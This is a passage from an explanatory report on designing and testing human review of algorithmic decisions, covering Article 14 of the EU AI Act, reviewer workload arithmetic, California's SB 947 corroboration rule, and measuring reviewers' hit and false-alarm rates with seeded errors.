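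A score can also change what people consider important, and neither warnings nor the right to override addresses this effect. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) asked whether seeing a risk score makes people pay more attention to risk and less to other values. Green reports that experiments with judges, law students and laypeople suggest that it does. In bail decisions, those other values include the liberty of a defendant who has not been convicted. A judge could check every score for accuracy and still give risk too much weight because it is the factor that comes with a number.

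### A false sense of security

Green's second charge, that oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable, is harder to test than his first because nobody can observe which systems agencies would have abandoned without the promise of a human check. His evidence comes from cases where officials used that promise as a defence.

Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive, but when the public objected, the service described it as merely a "second opinion" for staff. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required that judges receive a list of known concerns with the risk scores, and relied on their discretion to address those concerns. Green argues that this left judges with contradictory instructions, because they were supposed to benefit from the scores' accuracy while distrusting them,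 and to use the scores without letting them determine the sentence. In his view, the court would not have accepted the tool without human oversight, but had little evidence for accepting it with oversight.

This goes too far as a general rule. A system can be unsafe alone but useful to a person who has other information. The Allegheny scores were useful in this way even while some were wrong. But Green's practical proposal doesn't depend on that rule. He wants an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could not use the system until the public had reviewed this justification and a democratic body had approved it.

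Few agencies could present such evidence today. Allegheny County learned how its staff responded to wrong scores only because a fault had produced some, and by then the staff had been using the tool on real families for more than a year.

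## Designing the human review

The hotline staff in Allegheny County could avoid being misled by faulty scores partly because they had heard the caller, could open the records and had a supervisor to ask. An organisation that wants its reviewers to do as well has to arrange similar access to information and supervisors before it switches the system on.

Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,200 applications for housing support a day. Its AI system recommends granting or refusing each one, and the agency wants a human to have the final say. The agency should decide which errors the review is meant to catch before it decides at what point the human acts, who that human is and how long each case takes. If it starts by hiring ten reviewers, it fixes the time per case before it knows what they need to look for.

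### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the basic requirements for an agency in the EU. From 2 December 2027, they apply to listed high-risk uses like this one. The 2026 Omnibus did not change the article's wording, as the European Commission's *Article 14* shows.

Paragraph 1 requires the developer to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A system that only delivers a nightly file of decisions, with no way to open individual cases, would probably not qualify.

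Under paragraph 2, the aim of human review is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, so review supplements good data and testing.

Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The developer can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the example, the developer might build a screen that displays the applicant's documents and instruct the agency to limit caseloads.

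Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable reviewers to do:

| Clause | The reviewer must be able to | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Knows that nobody tested it on self-employed applicants; notices when refusals double overnight |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Works on a screen where "agree" is not already ticked |
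| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knows that a score of 72 is a rank, not a 72% chance |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Grants support against the recommendation |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halts new refusals without cutting off existing payments |

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five clauses, so a developer can argue about how much each one requires. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output, and it may be enough for staff to watch the system and be able to step in. The GDPR may still require more for individual decisions.

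Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Merely countersigning a colleague's confirmation presumably wouldn't count as separate verification, although the Act doesn't state this explicitly.

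The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception covers the settings where a false match can do the most damage. A national law could let the police make an arrest after one person had checked the match, even though a stadium would need two people to check a match before turning away a banned fan.

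Article 14 gives no numbers, such as minutes per case or a maximum caseload, and the European standard on human oversight is still a draft. Two guides are more specific. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) goes through the article clause by clause. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) in May 2026, is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. It goes well beyond the Act on workload, second reviewers and the power to stop a system, but it does not test legal compliance.

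### Which errors, and how much time to react

The agency's list of possible errors might begin like this:

- The system reads a missing income record as zero. A reviewer can notice this by opening the original record.
- It attaches a namesake's debts to the applicant. A reviewer has to compare dates of birth or phone the applicant.
- It doesn't know that the applicant lost her job last week. Only she can supply that fact.
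- It refuses seasonal workers too often. No single file reveals this, because each refusal looks plausible on its own.

The first three entries show that the agency's reviewers need the original records, a telephone and permission to use it. The fourth is a job for someone else, because caseworkers can't prevent discrimination one file at a time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned.

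Gaube and colleagues also rank three possible goals of oversight by how demanding they are. In a handover, a human takes charge when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means finding wrong outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means that the human and the AI together do better than either alone. Human-AI combinations did not achieve synergy on average in the pooled experiments, so the agency would be wise to plan for error detection and not rely on synergy.

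The agency also needs to know how long each error takes to cause harm. A reviewer must notice the problem, decide what to do and act within that time. AESIA gives the example of a smart insulin pump whose sensor fails. The system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the patient injects it without a doctor having checked it. A doctor who reads the data the next morning is too late to prevent the injection. The pump needs a built-in maximum dose, or a check that the patient can do before injecting.

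Deployers can often give reviewers more time. The benefits agency does not have to send a refusal within seconds of the system's recommendation, and holding the letter for two days harms the applicant far less than a wrong refusal would.

### When the human acts

A human can review a decision before it takes effect, when an alert goes off, or afterwards. The EDPS considers oversight of the running system the most consequential kind because the reviewer can still intervene before the output takes effect. Review at this stage is the natural choice for decisions that are hard to undo, such as stopping someone's rent support. It also takes the most staff time, since a person must review every case before it can proceed, and the work is repetitive.

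Acting on alerts saves most of that labour, but it works only if the problem triggers an alert. The EDPS's list of flawed assumptions includes the belief that a system will hand atypical cases to a human. A system that has attached a namesake's debts to an applicant may recommend refusing her with very high confidence, because a person with those debts would be refused, so an alert triggered by low confidence would miss her case. The agency could add alerts that don't depend on the system's confidence, for instance whenever a recommendation contradicts last year's decision about the same household.

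Checking afterwards suits decisions that the agency can easily reverse, and it is the only way to find patterns like the one affecting seasonal workers. But it comes too late for someone who has already lost a flat. AESIA notes that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, and that weaker human oversight requires stricter checks and governance elsewhere.

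The benefits agency could combine all this by letting the system grant support automatically, having a person review every proposed refusal before the letter goes out, and checking a sample of the grants later. Refusals would get the earlier check because a wrong one may cause someone to lose their home, while the agency may be able to recover money it granted by mistake. The automatic grants would still need a legal basis under the GDPR, because a grant has legal effects too.

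### Who reviews

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise four conditions that other researchers have set for an effective reviewer:

1. **Causal power.** The reviewer has the means to intervene.
2. **Epistemic access.** They know enough to recognise a risk and deal with it.
3. **Self-control.** They are in charge of their own actions, so they are not exhausted, for example.
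4. **Fitting intentions.** They want to do the job properly.

The legal tests of competence and authority cover the first two. The other two depend largely on working conditions, so a deployer can lose them without changing its written procedures, for example by moving reviews to the end of a night shift.

The agency can choose reviewers who are experts in the subject or reviewers trained to detect AI failures. An experienced caseworker knows which documents a landlord should have supplied and what an ordinary file looks like, while a failure specialist is more likely to suspect that a data feed has broken. The caseworker is the better choice for individual refusals, because most errors on the agency's list concern the applicant's circumstances. The specialist should monitor the overall figures and be easy to reach when a caseworker sees something odd.

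Both kinds of reviewer need training on the specific system they review. The checklist calls for this training to be mandatory and to cover the system's limits and possible failures, with exercises based on known cases. An update can make that training obsolete, so the EDPS wants organisations to reassess the whole oversight procedure whenever they change the system.

Reviewers must have authority in practice as well as on paper. According to the checklist, their task description should explicitly allow overrides. A reviewer who needs a manager's signature to override the system, but not to agree with it, does not fully have that authority. Under the checklist, reviewers should also be able to stop the whole system over a suspected systemic fault "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences". That protection must cover less obvious reprisals, such as a poor appraisal for being slow.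 It would help if the reviewers' line manager were neither the person who bought the system nor someone whose budget depends on refusing applications.

### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

If the recommendation appears at the top of the screen, everything the reviewer reads afterwards tends to become a reason for or against it. The agency has three main options:

- **Recommendation first.** This is the quickest option. It suits simple checks, such as whether the system has copied a figure correctly, but offers the least protection against automation bias.
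- **Case first.** The reviewer reads the file and records a provisional decision, and only then sees the recommendation. If the two differ, the reviewer looks again and gives a reason for the final choice.
- **No recommendation.** The reviewer decides without ever seeing the output, and the agency compares the two afterwards. This gives the most independent judgement, but a reviewer who never learns that the system spotted a forged payslip cannot benefit from it.

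For refusals, it is usually best for the reviewer to read the case before seeing the score. The score then can't influence the reviewer's first view, and the recorded provisional decision is evidence that the reviewer formed one. This takes nearly as long as deciding from scratch. Reviewers may also cling to their first answer, which matters in hiring and lending, where many professionals already ignore good advice. Asking for a written reason whenever the provisional decision differs from the system's, whichever prevails, makes it a little harder for reviewers to cling to their first answer or simply defer to the system.

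The file should contain the original documents, not just the system's summary of them, because a summary repeats whatever the system misread. The checklist also includes confidence scores and a plain-language account of the reasoning in each case. The scores made no significant difference in the 2024 pooled analysis, so they matter less than the documents.

The EDPS recommends masking sensitive data that the reviewer does not need. Hiding an applicant's nationality, for instance, removes one opportunity for prejudice. However, an analyst checking the overall figures for discrimination needs that information, so the agency should hide it from caseworkers but not from the analyst.

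### Time and workload

Reviewers with too little time have to choose what to skip. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better when they looked for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak, or concentrated on borderline cases. Some chose the answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

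These were design workshops and did not establish which strategy catches the most errors. Still, the preference for enjoyable cases suggests that reviewers who can't check everything will leave the tedious files unread if they choose for themselves, so the agency should decide which cases they check.

The number of reviewers follows from simple arithmetic:

reviewers = (decisions per day × minutes per case) ÷ (60 × productive hours per reviewer).

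Reviewing 1,200 decisions a day at 12 minutes each takes 240 hours. If each reviewer has six productive hours a day, the agency needs 40 reviewers at work every day. If staff are absent on one working day in six because of leave, illness or training, it must employ 48. Ten reviewers would have only 60 hours a day in total, or three minutes a case.

| Arrangement | Reviews per day | Minutes per review | Reviewers at work |
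|---|---|---|---|
| Every case in full | 1,200 | 12 | 40 |
| Every case, with ten reviewers | 1,200 | 3 | 10 |
| Only refusals, if a quarter of cases are refusals | 300 | 12 | 10 |
| Every case, and one in ten twice | 1,320 | 12 | 44 |

The second and third rows both cost ten salaries. Ten people glance at every file in the second row, while in the third they properly read the 300 files where a decision could hurt someone. The third is nearly always the better use of the money, provided that the law allows the agency to automate the grants.

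The 12-minute figure should come from a trial, not from the budget. The agency can time experienced caseworkers as they read the documents, make any necessary phone calls and write down a reason. If the average combines many eight-minute files with a few that take an hour, a strict quota will tempt reviewers to rush the long ones, which probably need review most.

The checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight, rotation between tasks to prevent habituation, and compulsory "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. These measures reduce each reviewer's productive hours. If each reviewer has five productive hours instead of six, the same workload requires 48 reviewers instead of 40, not counting holiday cover.

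### Second reviewers and disagreements

The checklist calls for more than one person to independently review decisions that have legal effects or a high impact, such as disciplinary proceedings and the withdrawal of funds. The reviews are independent only if the second reviewer has not seen the first one's answer, since otherwise the second approval mostly reflects trust in a colleague.

Suppose the system handles 1,200 cases a day and gets 5% of them, or 60, wrong. Each reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly objects to 2% of the correct outputs. One reviewer per case would catch 24 errors. If two reviewers checked each case independently, at least one of them would catch about 38. That figure is optimistic because two people looking at the same misleading screen tend to miss the same errors.

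The two reviewers would also disagree with each other on about 74 cases a day, and the system would be right in about 45 of those. If any objection automatically won, the agency would overturn more correct outputs than wrong ones. It therefore needs someone to settle disputes, who should read the file before learning who said what. For a biometric match, letting one refusal win makes more sense, because usually nothing then happens to the person.

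The EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaker process for disagreements between reviewers, or between a reviewer and a system with high confidence, with escalation to senior management where necessary. But if reviewers must defend their decisions to a senior manager only when they contradict the system, they may agree with it to avoid the scrutiny. Nevada's planned appeals tool has the same flaw, since the department investigates when a referee disagrees with it. The agency can reduce this pressure by also sending the senior manager some cases where the reviewer agreed with the system.

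### Disregard, override, reverse, stop

Article 14 uses several verbs for rejecting what a system does without defining them. In practice, they call for different functions:

- **Disregard** means setting the output aside and deciding from the file. The case must be able to move forward without a score.
- **Override** means replacing the output with the reviewer's decision. This should take no more clicks than agreeing.
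- **Reverse** means undoing something that has already taken effect. The agency has to restore the payments, correct the record and tell anyone who received the wrong result, such as the landlord.
- **Stop** means halting the system for everyone.

Reversing a decision is the part of human review that is easiest to underestimate. Changing "refused" to "granted" in one database achieves little if the payment office copied the refusal the night before. The agency should run a test reversal through the whole chain and check whether the money arrives.

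Stopping the system requires a safe state and a plan for the work that piles up. For the benefits agency, a safe state might mean that existing payments continue and no refusals go out. For AESIA's insulin pump, stopping the insulin could harm the patient, so the developer has to define a safer state, such as a fixed dose set by a doctor, with an alarm. If the benefits agency has no staff to decide cases by hand while the system is off, managers will be reluctant to let anyone use the stop button.

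### California's corroboration rule

A deployer can follow all these steps and still get a weak review if the reviewer looks only at the system's own data. California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, does not rule this out. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if the human can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

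GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reprints the signed text, which lists two sources the human may use, joined by "or". The first is "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output", where ADS stands for the automated decision system. The second is other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews.

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. It required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, according to a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947* (2026). Unions and privacy groups supported the bill as a way to stop employers from outsourcing such decisions to machines. Business groups replied that it would burden companies of every size and that any misstep would lead to costly litigation, even for the smallest. Legislators also removed the closing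 of workers' accounts from the decisions that need corroboration and replaced "worker" with "employee", according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The law would therefore probably not help a driver like those who sued Uber in Amsterdam if California treated that driver as an independent contractor.

#### Checking the machine with its own numbers

SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) objects that the human reviewer may only be checking the system's decision against the system's own figures. It cites Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, where software tracked how long each worker's scanner sat idle. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that the system generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. About 300 of the roughly 2,500 full-time staff lost their jobs for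 inefficiency in little more than a year. The supervisors' power to override the system does not show how often they used it, or on what basis.

Whether a manager can find an error by checking the log depends on where the error is. Suppose the software flags a warehouse worker for 47 idle minutes. If it added up the log wrongly, a manager who opens the log will see the mistake. If her scanner was broken, the log contains the same false information as the score, so it will seem to confirm the score. If she spent the time helping an injured colleague, the log is accurate but the conclusion is unjust. A manager can find out about the broken scanner or the injured colleague only by asking her or someone who was there.

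The system's own data therefore has some value. Original records can expose a fault like the one in Allegheny County, where the tool had misread them. SB 947 also gives a conscientious manager good grounds to reject an accurate log as "incomplete" or "misleading". But it doesn't require the manager to look for evidence that the log is either, and a manager told to "corroborate" may look for support instead. It would be better to tell the manager to check whether there is an innocent explanation.

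Employers have some reason to do more than the minimum. In a dispute over corroboration, once someone has shown that the employer used such a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove that it complied or that it did not rely primarily on the system. A printout of the system's own data is weak evidence for this. The quoted phrase omits terminations, although the rest of the clause mentions them, so employers may dispute whether the burden applies to dismissals. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. This is stricter than the text, but it is better advice than doing the minimum.

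The extra work need not be large. Before dismissing anyone, an employer could require one piece of evidence from outside the system and the worker's account. At a warehouse with Baltimore's figures, talking with each of the 300 people for an hour would take about one hour per working day. Warnings also count as discipline, so they would add to this, but a shorter check might be enough for them.

SB 947 forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights, complain or assist an investigation, but it doesn't mention a reviewing manager who simply declines to corroborate. An employer that wants honest answers should protect these managers itself.

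### When not to deploy

Any step of the design can show that the system should not be used. The harm may come faster than a person can react, with no built-in limit to prevent it. The reviewers may have no information that would reveal the errors on the list. There may be no safe way to stop the system. In each case, a reviewer would be responsible for harm they had no means to prevent.

The EDPS checklist adds that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks. The checklist doesn't define "frequent", and the reason for the interventions matters as much as their number. Suppose caseworkers change 15% of a system's recommendations. The system may be working as intended if they do so because applicants bring new documents, but if the cause is that it can't read payslips from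 small employers, the agency should repair it before putting it into production.

Staffing needs can also rule out a system. Suppose an agency handles 1,200 applications a day and a caseworker without the system needs 15 minutes for each, so the agency needs 50 caseworkers a day. With the system, a proper review takes 12 minutes, which requires 40 people and saves ten posts. If the business case promises to save 40 posts, 30 of those come from cutting the review to three minutes and ten from the software. An agency that can afford only ten reviewers cannot properly review all 1,200 cases.

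An agency without enough reviewers may still be able to use the system for narrower tasks, such as sorting documents, proposing grants but not refusals, or handling only the groups on which it has been tested. Refusing to deploy the system can also do harm. If applicants now wait five months for a decision, a system with known faults might do less harm than the delay, so the agency should compare it with the present process rather than with a perfect one. But if the agency goes ahead without enough reviewers, it should describe the decisions as automated, find a legal basis for them and give applicants the safeguards that the law attaches to automated decisions.

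## Testing whether the review works

A benefits agency can hire 40 reviewers, give them 12 minutes a case and still not know how many wrong refusals they catch. Its records show that a person opened each file and clicked a button, but not whether that person would have noticed a wrong output.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found this problem among employers that use automated recruitment tools. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of these employers believed the tools only supported their hiring managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making the decisions alone. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review them all. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections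 as solely automated, even though a human clicked on each one. This manager would have done very well on a test that used only green candidates, so an employer has to test the review of each type of output separately.

### Checklists or experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking whether an organisation meets Article 14 of the AI Act. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to check, for example, whether reviewers have been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. The second is an empirical test, in which reviewers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly.

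A checklist is easy to use, but a workplace can meet every item on it while its reviewers catch no errors. There is also no clear point at which the list is complete, since an auditor could always add another item about skills or the length of shifts. An experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs people who know how to run one, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiment, for instance whether to do so after each update to the AI or change of staff.

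Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, with an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. But a well-prepared deployer can give clear answers to a checklist whether or not its reviewers are any good. It would be better to base the choice on the stakes. Every system can go through a checklist, which will reveal a missing override button before anyone pays for an experiment. If reviewers are the main protection against serious harm, the deployer should test them too, though this need not be a scientific study. Several items on the EDPS checklist are small experiments, such as regularly injecting anomalies and testing staff without the system.

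Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because an organisation can always claim in hindsight that it chose the best possible one. Setting the pass mark before the test makes that claim harder to defend. In *Human review*, part of its guidance for auditing AI, the ICO expects a written test plan that states the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and a report of the results to senior management.

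*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes outside tests of the AI monitors that watch AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, but finds no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

### Hits and false alarms

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, so a single score is not enough. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made on uncertain evidence, requires two measurements:

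- **Hit rate:** the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override.
- **False-alarm rate:** the share of right outputs that reviewers override.

A reviewer who overrides every decision or none of them is no use, even though the first has a perfect hit rate and the second has no false alarms.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 300 are wrong, and each override reverses the result. Reviewers override 60% of the wrong outputs. The outcome depends on how many right ones they override as well:

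| | False-alarm rate 4% | False-alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 120 | 120 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 388 | 97 |
| Errors without review | 300 | 300 |
| Errors after review | 508 | 217 |

At a false-alarm rate of 4%, the reviewers catch most of the errors but still make the results worse, because there are about 32 correct outputs for every wrong one.

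Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil. With *W* wrong and *R* right outputs, a hit rate of *H* and a false-alarm rate of *F*, that means *H* × *W* > *F* × *R*. Dividing both sides by *F* × *W* gives

*H* / *F* > *R* / *W*.

The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate must therefore exceed the ratio of right to wrong outputs, which is 9,700 / 300, or 32.3. Reviewers with a 60% hit rate and a 4% false-alarm rate fall short, at 15. If their false-alarm rate were 1%, the result would be 60, which is high enough. The break-even false-alarm rate for a 60% hit rate is about 1.9%.

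A test result showing that review reduces errors may no longer hold after the system improves. If an update cuts the wrong outputs from 300 to 100 in 10,000, there are now 99 right outputs for every wrong one. Reviewers who still override 60% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the right ones will correct 60 and spoil 99, leaving 139 errors instead of the 100 there would be without review.

When each override reverses the result, the rule means that review reduces errors only if more than half of overrides are right. In the example, 180 of 568 overrides (32%) are right at the higher false-alarm rate, and 180 of 277 (65%) at the lower one. This form of the rule is easier to check because an agency can estimate the share from a sample of its overrides, without knowing how many errors the reviewers missed.

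#### Ability and caution

The two rates together show whether reviewers are bad at telling right outputs from wrong ones or merely too quick to override. Signal detection theory separates these as sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion (*c*):

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means the reviewer is better at telling right AI decisions from wrong ones, and a higher *c* means they want more evidence before overriding one.

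Reviewers with a false-alarm rate of 4% have a *d′* of about 2.0, and those with 1% have about 2.6. A manager can't raise the first group's *d′* by telling them to override less often. If they became cautious enough to cut false alarms to 1% but their ability stayed the same, the standard model predicts that their hit rate would fall to about 37%. They would correct 112 outputs and spoil 97, leaving 285 errors, hardly better than the 300 without any review. To do much better, they need better information or training.

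Reviewers can become more or less cautious without any change in their accuracy score. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they needed to say so. If fraud investigators also came to need less evidence, they would accuse more innocent people while their overall accuracy stayed the same.

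#### When one kind of error is worse

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are all proposed refusals of housing support. If a reviewer misses a wrong one, someone goes without support they are entitled to. If the reviewer overrides a right one, the agency pays someone who isn't entitled. Let *m* be the harm of a wrong output left standing and *s* the harm of a right output spoiled. The rule becomes

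*H* / *F* > (*R* / *W*) × (*s* / *m*).

If the agency considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful grant, the threshold falls from 32.3 to 10.8. Reviewers with rates of 60% and 4% now pass. They increase errors from 300 to 508 but reduce the weighted harm from 900 to 748.

For proposed grants the weights are reversed, because overriding a correct grant produces a wrongful refusal. The threshold rises to 97, and even reviewers with a false-alarm rate of 1% raise the weighted harm from 300 to 411. An agency should therefore choose its weights before it sees the results, so that it can't pick the ones that make its review look worthwhile.

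### Seeded errors

To measure the hit rate, a tester needs outputs known to be wrong, and can get them by seeding errors among real cases. Other fields have used this method for years. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners check, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but has not disclosed. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information.

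#### Tests that people know about

Reviewers may do better in an announced test than in their ordinary work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, and none reported recognising a planted case. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12% of the same cancers.

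Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how common cancer was, at about 1% of cases in the clinic and 50% in the laboratory, although the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. People who rarely find something become less likely to report it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. A training day on which half the outputs are wrong will therefore probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch when only 3% are wrong.

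Too many seeds can distort the work in the same way. Adding 60 to the 10,000 outputs raises the share of wrong ones only from 3% to 3.6%, but adding 1,000 would raise it to nearly 12%. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a related effect on a platform where people look for cancerous blood cells. A fifth of the ordinary images showed such cells. People missed fewer cancerous cells in these images when half of the practice images with feedback were cancerous, instead of a fifth.

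Managers might want to use this effect to keep reviewers alert, but doing so can also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, had this drawback. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Seeding is therefore better established as a way to measure review than as a way to improve it.

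#### Which errors to plant

Seeded errors are useful only if they resemble the system's own. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces, including pairs that commercial face recognition systems had wrongly matched. Reviewers caught about 91% of the false matches that occur only at a looser security setting, but 79% of those that get through a stricter one. A stricter system makes fewer false matches, but the people it wrongly matches look more alike. At the stricter setting, results also varied considerably between systems of similar accuracy. A supplier's standard set of test errors may therefore be a poor measure of how well a deployer's reviewers catch real errors, and the deployer needs new seeded errors when it changes the system or its threshold.

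The test also needs correct outputs, so that the tester can measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them. The same reviewers rejected a third of the true matches. If reviewers catch 79% of false matches but reject 33% of true ones, review reduces errors only when there are fewer than about 2.4 true matches for every false one, and a working system should produce far more. The 33% rate is probably too high for ordinary use, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest true pairs and made only three of each person's 12 pairs true.

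Testers tend to plant errors that are easy to make up, such as a wrong date of birth. Missing information can be harder to notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but a benefits agency should still test them with a file that is missing a document as well as one with a wrong figure. Litvak didn't measure false alarms and doesn't know whether the planted errors resemble those in real papers, so we can't tell from the scores whether the AI reviewers would be useful in practice.

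#### Running the test safely

A planted refusal must never reach a real applicant. Evans and colleagues used fictitious names and revealed that a case was planted only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. The benefits agency could invent an applicant, but a conscientious reviewer may phone her. Someone on the test team has to answer, or the test will penalise reviewers for making a check that the agency wants.

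Anyone with an interest in the result can also distort it. Reviewers may warn one another about suspicious files, a manager may tell them in advance which week the test will run, and a team that wants good figures may plant errors nobody could miss. Someone outside the reviewers' line of management should therefore choose the planted errors and spread them over months.

#### How much 60 cases can show

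Suppose reviewers catch 36 of 60 seeded errors. The measured hit rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 71%. From this result, an agency could not say with much confidence that it had missed a promised rate of 70% or met a promised rate of 50%. Narrowing the margin to about plus or minus five percentage points would take around 370 seeded errors. Splitting the 60 among ten reviewers leaves six each, far too few to judge any one reviewer.

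Measuring the false-alarm rate requires an even larger sample because small differences matter. If reviewers override 5 of 500 right outputs, the measured rate is 1%, with a confidence interval from about 0.4% to 2.3%. The break-even rate of 1.9% lies inside that interval, so this test can't show whether review reduces errors or adds to them.

### Deciding the same cases again

Seeds reveal only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. To find other kinds, the agency can use a blind re-decision, in which an experienced caseworker decides a sample of real cases again without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision.

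Overrides are the best place to start because they are few and show directly whether review helps. If the second caseworker supports 32 of 100 randomly chosen overrides, the 95% confidence interval for the share supported is about 24% to 42%. The whole interval is below half, so review is probably adding errors overall.

Missed errors are harder to find this way. In the example with 4% false alarms, reviewers agree with 9,432 outputs, and only 120 of those are wrong. A 10% sample of the logs, the rate the EDPS gives as an example, would contain about 12 missed errors among 943 cases. If the second caseworker wrongly disagrees with 2% of the correct results, they will report about 19 errors that don't exist, more than the 12 or so real ones they could find. A third person has to settle the disagreements, preferably with new information, such as from a call to the applicant.

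A deployer can make the test result look better by choosing which cases are sampled or by tidying the files beforehand. Drawing cases at random within each type of output prevents selective sampling, and copying each file when the original decision is made prevents the tidying.

#### Taking the system away

Blind re-decision tests the result, but it doesn't show how the AI's recommendation influenced the reviewer. The agency can find out by hiding the recommendation in some randomly chosen cases. If the same staff refuse 20% of applicants when they can't see the recommendation and 30% of a comparable group when they can, it has influenced them, though someone still has to check which decisions were right.

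Regular tests without the system also show whether reviewers can still do the job, but not how well they resist a wrong recommendation. Edakoth and colleagues hid the systems' verdicts from their reviewers, and note that people who see a verdict may be less likely to catch false matches. Staff may also take extra care when the usual score is missing. If managers allow more time for these cases or pick easy ones, the comparison is invalid.

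### What minutes, agreement and override rates can show

Most organisations already have some data on their reviewers, and it costs much less to analyse than an experiment.

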